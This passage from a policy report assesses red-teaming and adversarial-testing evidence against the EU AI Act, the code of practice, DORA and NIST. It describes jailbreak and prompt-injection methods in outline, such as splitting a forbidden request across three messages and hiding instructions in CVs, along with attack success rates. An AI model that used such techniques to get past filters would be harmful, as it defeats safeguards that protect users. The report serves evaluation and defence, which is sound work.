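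Official enforcement didn't make up for these weaknesses. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

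The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, which include interviewing companies and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. DLA Piper advises employers to expect stricter enforcement.

The AI Act is better designed because it presumes that models above a compute threshold are covered, requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and lets the Commission test models itself. But it also has no pass mark. If the AI Office only checked that each Model Report contained every listed item, it would be doing much the same as the New York officials who reviewed 32 audits and found one problem.

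### How the EU tests its banks

The EU already has a much more demanding testing regime in finance under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 26 requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers try to break in by imitating the methods of real criminals or hostile states. Firms must do this at least every three years, although their supervisor can change the frequency.

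The testers attack the live systems behind critical or important functions, such as payments, rather than a copy built for the test. The bank works out which functions to include, but the authority must validate the scope. Current intelligence about real attackers guides the test. If gangs have recently entered banks through their suppliers' accounts, the testers should try that route. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 requires the active attack phase to last at least 12 weeks. The code of practice, by comparison, gives 20 business days as an example for an entire evaluation.

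Under Article 27, external testers must:

- be highly suitable and reputable
- have proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming
- hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state, or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework
- provide independent assurance or an audit report on how they manage the risks of the test
- carry professional indemnity insurance

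A bank can use its own staff as testers if the authority approves and is satisfied that there are enough resources and no conflicts of interest. Even then, the threat intelligence must come from outside the bank, and the bank must hire external testers for every third test. Banks classed as significant, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use external testers.

After the test, the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings, its plans for fixing them and documents showing that it followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation. This confirms only that the test met the requirements, so a bank can get one even if the testers broke in.

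| | Local Law 144 | DORA | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test? | The employer | The bank, subject to validation | The provider, but it must cover four specified risks |
| What must follow a bad result? | Nothing under this law | A plan to fix the problems | No release until the provider finds the risk acceptable |
| What does the authority do? | Relied mainly on complaints | Attests to each test | Receives the report and can investigate |

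Some of DORA's features would suit AI well. The AI Office could comment on a provider's attack scenarios before testing starts, and providers could submit a repair plan with their results. Other features wouldn't transfer, because a test every three years would be useless for a model that changes every few months, and the most dangerous version may be an internal one that no customer can use.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

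Feffer and colleagues warn of "security theater" and argue that public discussion of red-teaming does more to reassure regulators than to provide a concrete solution.

Their six case studies give some support to this criticism. Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Companies often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders had difficulty telling whether the fixes worked. Only three of the six published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none disclosed the full cost. Internal teams may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and external teams willing to recommend it often can't enforce it.

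The best reply comes from the same case studies. In every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A company that finds a jailbreak, fixes it and then releases the model has still used the test properly. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective work privately. Their cases date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how leading companies work now.

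An older warning from Wood and Duggan about red-teaming in general complicates its use as legal evidence. They argued that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one could lead people to share less information about vulnerabilities. If a regulator punished every provider whose red team found a serious flaw, providers would be safest hiring a weak red team. Regulators should therefore treat a flaw that the provider found, reported and fixed as a sign that its testing works, and reserve penalties for flaws it hid or ignored.

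Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to ask before, during and after a test to make exercises more useful. Several are hard to answer with paperwork alone, including what level of risk is acceptable for the vulnerability, whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's, who is in charge of the fix, and how anyone will know that it worked.

### Warning signs

An assessor can look for five signs that a file records activity without saying much about risk. Each can have an innocent explanation:

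| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No stated attacker | The test was open-ended | The risk scenarios and the testers' instructions |
| No failures reported | The safeguards are strong | Proof that the same testers can break a weaker model |
| No fix traced to a finding | The failures were trivial | The decision on each failure, with a name and date |
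| The version tested isn't the version sold | The differences are harmless | A list of changes since the test, and a partial retest |
| No result would have changed the decision | The provider hadn't written its criteria down | Release criteria dated before the test |

The fourth sign is easy to miss because product names stay the same. A provider might test a model on 1 May, relax its filter on 20 May because customers complained about refusals, and release it on 1 June under the same name. The test results would be accurate for the version tested, but that version would be safer than the one on sale.

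The last sign is the most serious, because a test that can't influence a decision is useless as a safeguard, however well it was done. An assessor can often spot this sign from the dates. If the company announced its launch date on 1 March and the red team started on 10 March with a deadline two days before launch, there was no time to fix anything substantial. An assessor can also interview the people who approved the release separately and ask what result would have made them delay it. Vague or contradictory answers suggest that they never had a threshold.

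Interviews also help check the rest of the file. Kim and colleagues built their assurance method around questions for each group involved in a system, from leaders and developers to users and the people it affects, and combined the answers with a review of data, models and test results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. Early results suggest it can find problems specific to a system, but six expert interviews and two trials are too few to show how reliably it does so.

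A quick way to check a thick file is to follow one failure through it. Suppose the red team got past a filter on 12 April by splitting a forbidden request across three messages. The file should contain the three messages, the model's replies, the judge's ruling, the name of the engineer who took on the problem, and the change they made. It should also show a retest with new attacks of the same kind, because blocking the original messages may not stop variations on them. The release memo should mention the failure. If the record ends at the judge's ruling, the assessor should ask the engineers what happened next, then check a few more failures at random for the same gap.

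## Testing a crowdsourced corpus against each requirement

A provider that replays 10,000 stored attacks and records no success has met a few of the requirements in full, many in part, and the most demanding ones not at all. The exact verdicts depend on how it ran the test, so suppose the following:

- The provider has signed the code of practice, and its model is a general-purpose model with systemic risk.
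- Without its filter, the model gives useful help with biological weapons, so the case for release depends on the filter.
- The attacks come from public contests. Most are prompt injections or jailbreaks aimed at ordinary policy violations.
- The engineers who built the filter ran each attack once against the finished product. They did this two weeks before release, at a checkpoint named in the provider's safety framework.
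- One language model judged the responses, and nobody compared its rulings with human ones.
- The report names the corpus, the model version and the judge, and describes the procedure. It doesn't describe an attacker or state any limitations.

For Articles 9 and 15, we assume instead that the maker of the applicant-ranking tool ran the same test on it. NIST's recommendations are voluntary, so "not met" in the NIST rows means only that a company can't claim to have followed them.

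| Requirement | Verdict | Reason | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 55(1)(a):** standardised, state-of-the-art protocols | Partly met | The procedure is fixed, but fixed attacks alone lag behind published methods | A written protocol that includes adaptive attacks |
| **Article 55(1)(a):** adversarial testing aimed at systemic risks | Partly met | The attacks are genuine, but few concern systemic risks | Attacks for each risk, and action on the findings |
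| **Annex XI:** evaluation strategies and results | Partly met | The report gives a result but no limitations | Success criteria, judge's error rates, limitations |
| **Annex XI:** measures for adversarial testing | Met | The report describes how the provider got and ran the attacks | Nothing |
| **Code:** lighter-touch checks | Met | This was an automated test at a planned trigger point | Nothing, until the next trigger point |
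| **Code:** post-release monitoring | Not met | The test ended before release | Repeat runs, new attacks, access for outside evaluators |
| **Code:** open-ended testing | Not met | Nobody could follow up a surprising answer | Testers who choose their own methods and goals |
| **Code:** internal validity | Partly met | The sample is large but full of near-copies, and nobody checked the judge | Results by attack family, repeats, human labels |
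| **Code:** external validity | Not met | Nothing links the attacks to real attackers | A described attacker and live results |
| **Code:** reproducibility | Partly met | Others could rerun the attacks, but don't have the texts or settings | Secure release to the AI Office |
| **Code:** elicitation | Not met | Nobody tried to bring out the model's full abilities | Expert work on a version without safeguards |
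| **Code:** testing of safeguards | Partly met | The filter faced real attacks, but none adapted to it | Adaptive attacks on the filter |
| **Code:** outside evaluation | Not met | The provider's own engineers ran the test | A qualified, independent evaluator |
| **Article 9:** thresholds set in advance | Not met | The maker set no limit before testing | A dated threshold for each hazard |
| **Article 15:** resilience to attack | Partly met | Some attacks resemble instructions hidden in CVs | Attacks rewritten for the ranking task |
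| **NIST Measure 1.3:** independent assessors | Not met | The testers had built the filter | Other staff, or outsiders |
| **NIST Measure 2.1:** test records | Met | The report names the test set, metric and tools | Nothing |
| **NIST Measure 2.3:** realistic conditions | Partly met | The product is the real one, but the attacks come from other settings | Live attacks on the product |
| **NIST Measure 2.5:** limits of the results | Not met | The report doesn't state any | A paragraph stating them |
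| **NIST Measure 2.6:** risk within tolerance | Not met | The provider stated no tolerance | A tolerance, and evidence about the remaining risk |
| **NIST Measure 2.7 and MS-2.7-007:** security red-teaming | Partly met | The corpus covers prompt injection but not, for example, data poisoning | Tests of the missing attack types, or reasons for omitting them |
| **NIST Measure 2.13:** checks on the tests themselves | Not met | Nobody knows how many successes the judge misses | Human labels and a test on a weaker model |
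| **NIST MP-2.3-005 and MS-4.2-001:** regular adversarial testing | Partly met | The provider ran one test | A schedule |
| **NIST MS-2.8-002:** red-teamers' instructions | Not met | The file lacks the contests' instructions | Copies from the organisers |

The corpus fully meets only three of the 24 requirements. Two concern records, and the third is a quick check that the code exempts from its quality standards. A provider could meet all three even if its filter would fail on its first day on the market.

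### Early checks, monitoring and reproducibility

Stored attacks suit early checks because they are cheap to run, automatic and the same every time. They also help when a new version comes out, since newer models aren't always harder to break. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attackers on three Anthropic models. Rewording a harmful request once to make it more persuasive worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, but 7.63% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model for each, so some of the difference may come from the attackers. Running one stored set of reworded requests on both versions would have removed that doubt.

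Monitoring begins when a model goes on the market, so a test that ended two weeks earlier can't count towards it, however suitable the corpus is. Replaying the corpus every month would catch old flaws that return, but it wouldn't bring in new attacks the way a bug bounty would, or fulfil the separate duty to give outside evaluators access.

Reproducibility is the easiest of the three parts of rigour to fix. The provider could give the AI Office the attack texts, the settings, the code and the judge's instructions. If it licensed a private corpus, it should check that the licence allows it to share the texts. Reproducing the zero wouldn't make it more informative, though, because a second run would have the same gaps as the first.

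Internal validity is harder to establish, mainly because of the judge. Franco had five leading language models review 6,840 responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. Four of the models each confirmed between 58% and 67% of the flags, and the fifth confirmed only 20%. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five agreed. The provider relied on one judge, so a reader can't tell whether its result of zero reflects a strong filter or a judge that rarely flags responses as harmful.

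### The filter and the model behind it

The safeguards row is only "partly met" because the case for release depends on the filter, and the code requires more thorough testing when it does.

Franco's study is the closest parallel to the provider's test. Of its 46,956 attempts on Fable 5 using fixed tricks such as ciphers, encodings and role-play, only 17 succeeded. An automated attacker that revised its prompts succeeded on 393 of 7,826 harmful requests, or 5%. The fixed tricks worked on at most 17 of the same requests, or 0.2%. Someone who saw only the fixed-trick results would have thought the model almost unbreakable.

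The parallel isn't exact, because Franco's fixed attacks came from six kinds of template and a varied human corpus would probably do better. No human expert took part, so the 5% isn't an upper limit. The adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two revisions, so an attacker wouldn't need unusual patience.

The corpus more clearly fails the elicitation requirement, because a refusal doesn't measure what the model can do. After 10,000 refusals, the provider still wouldn't know whether the model could design a pathogen.

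The provider can't use a data set to meet the outside-evaluation requirement, because the code's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines an independent external evaluator as "a natural or legal person".

### Does a replay count as adversarial testing?

Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act doesn't define the term. One could argue that replaying the corpus fails this requirement completely because nobody is trying to make the model fail. NIST made a similar distinction in its ARIA pilot, where it counted predefined prompts as model testing rather than red-teaming.

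On the better reading, replaying the corpus counts as adversarial testing but isn't enough. The code's list of evaluation methods includes "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing", so the term covers more than live red-teaming. A replay fits because people wrote the attacks to make a model misbehave, and the provider ran them for the same reason. The weakness is in what the attacks aim to do, since tricking a shopping assistant into giving a discount does little to identify a systemic risk.

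No court has settled the point. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the relevant parts of Articles 15 and 55. A provider that relies only on replay therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

### The hiring tool and the voluntary framework

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the maker of the applicant-ranking tool to define its metrics and thresholds before testing, so the maker has to set them and run the test again. Adding more attacks won't fix the omission. *Article 9* also requires the maker to judge the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. A low average success rate across 10,000 mixed attacks could hide a serious weakness to hidden text in CVs.

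Suppose the maker sets a limit that hidden text can put a weak candidate on the shortlist in at most one CV in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, the maker would need about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. Contest attacks that try to send emails wouldn't count towards the 1,500, but the maker could use their techniques to write new CVs.

Replay is much more useful for Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life, including in robustness and cybersecurity. After each update, rerunning every CV that once fooled the tool provides direct evidence of that consistency.

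A company that follows NIST voluntarily could fix several rows without any new attacks by writing down the limits of the results, asking organisers for the contest instructions, and having people check the judge. NIST also suggests sharing test results with whoever approves the release (MS-2.3-003) and measuring how often the company acts on recommendations from security checks (MS-2.7-006). The company can't do the second here because the test recorded no failures and so led to no recommendations.

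NIST suggests giving human subjects the option to revoke consent for future use of their data (MS-2.2-003). A provider that downloaded a crowdsourced corpus years ago may never hear that a contestant has withdrawn consent, so it should ask the organisers about withdrawals before each major test.

### The case for crowdsourced evidence

Some of the strongest support comes from companies that sell access to crowds. *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by Booth and Woolslayer, argues that the code makes red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties "no longer optional" for advanced AI. Both work for HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes and commented on drafts of the code. HackerOne's *What You Should Know About The Next Wave of EU AI Act* also presents red-teaming as a way for providers to find risks before they affect users.

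HackerOne has an obvious commercial interest, but it could still be right. In Anthropic's public demonstration, a crowd broke a filter that earlier testers couldn't. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the number of successful attacks in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end. A longer contest would probably have found more.

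Others value public participation for its own sake. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes public red-teaming as a new form of "public interrogation" of generative AI. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) covers a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that third parties can offer more depth, breadth and independence.

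One of the code's recitals cites the advantages of providers sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, which gives some support to shared collections of attacks. A small developer that can't afford its own contest could learn a lot from attacks collected in another contest that paid $40,000 in prizes.

Much of this supports testing with live crowds over replaying old attacks. Chowdhury's objection fully applies to the provider in the table, whose engineers chose the test and graded it themselves. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told the same workshop that red-teaming works better the more closely it mimics real use. By that standard, a bounty on the finished product provides better evidence than a collection of attacks on older models.

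### The case for experts with deep access

The opposing view is that severe risks require experts with much more access than the public has. The think tank IAPS (2024) asked NIST to recommend that developers give adequate access to their models for scrutiny. It was particularly concerned about models that could enable powerful cyberattacks, evade human control or make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons.

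This argument is very strong for the provider in the table. A contestant with a public account can't use the version without the filter, and usually can't tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work. For loss of control, testers may need to see the model's reasoning and its behaviour inside the company, and recruiting more contestants wouldn't give them access to either.

It is weaker for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker also lacks access to the model's weights. If someone hides instructions in a CV, for example, a judge can easily check whether the ranking changed. Crowds are well suited to this kind of testing, and requiring every tester to have a PhD would exclude people who are good at it.

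The two approaches can work together. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three kinds of outside work at the company: red-teaming to discover new risks, specialist assessments by groups such as government institutes, and independent research. She argued that all three are necessary.

### Which disagreements are about facts and which about law

Whether crowds find flaws that small expert teams miss is a factual question, which a test could answer by giving both groups the same product, budget and time. Another factual question is how well replaying the attacks in a corpus predicts the results of live attacks on new models. The evidence so far points to a large gap between replayed and live results, but almost all of it comes from a few models and kinds of attack.

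Speakers at the workshop also disagreed about how much AI testing resembles ordinary security testing. Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, considers finding AI vulnerabilities very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. Chowdhury thinks AI evaluation is more complex, because AI systems are probabilistic and it is hard to identify exactly what harm they cause and how. Bounty programmes should transfer well to AI if Ellis is right, but if Chowdhury is, a bounty can produce a long list of bad answers without the company learning what to fix.

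HackerOne's claim that bounties are "no longer optional" overstates what the code requires. The code mentions bounties in two places: a list of optional monitoring methods, and an appendix on protecting the company's own infrastructure, where bounties test public-facing endpoints and red-teaming tests network and physical access. Neither requires a bounty for jailbreaks, and providers can replace the infrastructure measures with others that achieve the same aims. HackerOne's claim about red-teaming is better supported, since Article 55 requires some form of adversarial testing.

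Booth and Woolslayer also write that signatories will be presumed to conform with the Act. But only a harmonised standard creates that presumption.

Whether a replay counts as adversarial testing is also a legal question. More experiments wouldn't answer it, although they could show that a replay isn't state of the art.

### Improving the same evidence in five steps

The provider can build on its existing replay. It should first add the missing limitations, success criteria and contest instructions to its report, and give the AI Office what it needs to rerun the test. Suppose it then chooses 40 forbidden goals concerning biological weapons, rewrites the stored attacks to target them, and runs a new replay. The attacks achieve none of the 40 goals.

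**1. The provider adds a held-back subset.** It asks a contest organiser to run attacks that no developer has seen. These are chosen at random and written by people who wrote none of the known attacks. The organiser runs each attack ten times, and people check a sample of the judge's rulings. If none of the held-back attacks succeeds, the provider has good evidence about stored attacks but still none about live ones.

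**2. A live contest on the actual product.** Gray Swan's late-2025 contest lasted three weeks and showed each participant anonymous model names in a random order, so that people wouldn't all choose the same famous target. A contest on biological weapons should be private, with vetted participants. Suppose the participants achieve three of the 40 goals.

Contest rules need as much care as replay rules. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, an entry succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. That rule makes sense for a product test, because a user might notice if an assistant stopped doing its job. But for their main results, they counted every entry that achieved the attacker's task, to match their automated tests. A provider whose product is an agent should report results under both rules.

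**3. Experts add an adaptive round.** A team of biologists and experienced jailbreakers spends at least 20 business days testing the model, with and without the filter. They know how the filter works and can depart from the 40 goals if they notice something worrying. They should also hold long conversations with the model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that safety training aimed at single exchanges often fails in longer conversations. Suppose this team achieves nine of the 40 goals.

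**4. Independent organiser.** A qualified outside organisation should run and score the tests, choose the judge and be able to publish the results. Appointing it before the contest would be cheaper, because otherwise it will have to repeat much of the work.

**5. Fix the flaws and retest.** Engineers change the filter, and the outside team tries to beat the new version with fresh attacks. *IH-Challenge* (2026) gives an example. Its red team of 127 remote workers revised their attacks on GPT-5 Mini and succeeded 36.2% of the time. Against a retrained version they succeeded 11.7% of the time, and adding an output monitor cut this to 7.1%. They made more attempts per task against the improved versions, so the fall wasn't due to less effort. But the tasks came from the same collection the training was based on, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

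| Step | Rows it changes |
|---|---|
| Complete the report | Annex XI strategies and results, reproducibility, Measure 2.5 and MS-2.8-002 become met |
| Held-back subset | Internal validity and Measure 2.13 become met |
| Live contest | Measure 2.3 becomes met; external validity and open-ended testing become partly met |
| Expert round | Elicitation, safeguard testing, external validity, open-ended testing and the Article 55 protocol row become met |
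| Independent organiser | Outside evaluation and Measure 1.3 become met |
| Fixes and retest | The Article 55 row on systemic risks becomes met; so does Measure 2.6, if the remaining risk is within a stated tolerance |

These verdicts apply only to biological weapons. The provider would need to do similar work on the other systemic risks, and loss of control needs entirely different tests. The provider would also need to keep monitoring and regularly testing the model for as long as it is on the market.

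"Met" here means that the provider tested properly, not that the model is safe enough. If testers still achieve two of the 40 goals in the retest, the provider has much better evidence than its earlier perfect score provided, and it may have to delay the release because of the result.

### Minimum packages

The law doesn't prescribe a single package, so these are the least that each kind of company could reasonably defend.

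**A frontier model provider** that has signed the code needs:

- expert tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed, for each systemic risk
- adaptive attacks on every safeguard that the case for release depends on
- a qualified outside evaluator for each risk, unless one of the code's exceptions applies
- a record of each serious finding, with the fix and the retest
- replays at planned checkpoints and after every update
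- a supply of new attacks after release, and continuing access for outside evaluators

A crowdsourced corpus can supply most of the fifth item and a starting point for the second. A provider that hasn't signed can use other methods, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators, and can give less detail in their Model Reports where their size makes this necessary.

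**A high-risk system provider** needs:

- a list of hazards, with a threshold for each one dated before the test
- attacks written for the product's real task, in numbers large enough to support the thresholds
- a live round by people who didn't build the defences
- a replay of every past successful attack after each update
- signed and dated test reports that identify the version

Resilience is hard to show without live attackers, although Articles 9 and 15 don't expressly require outside testers or live testing. The maker of the ranking tool should start collecting successful attacks now, even though the articles' duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

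**A company using NIST voluntarily** can match the package to the stakes. It needs:

- the version of the framework it follows, the actions it chose and its reasons for leaving others out
- a written risk tolerance
- a replay of relevant stored attacks, with the judge checked by people
- a short live exercise by staff who didn't build the system
- a statement of what the tests don't cover, sent to whoever approves the release
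- a date for the next test

For a chatbot that recommends television programmes, two colleagues could do the live exercise in a day. A bank whose chatbot can move customers' money should hire professionals, give them several weeks and let them attack the whole system.
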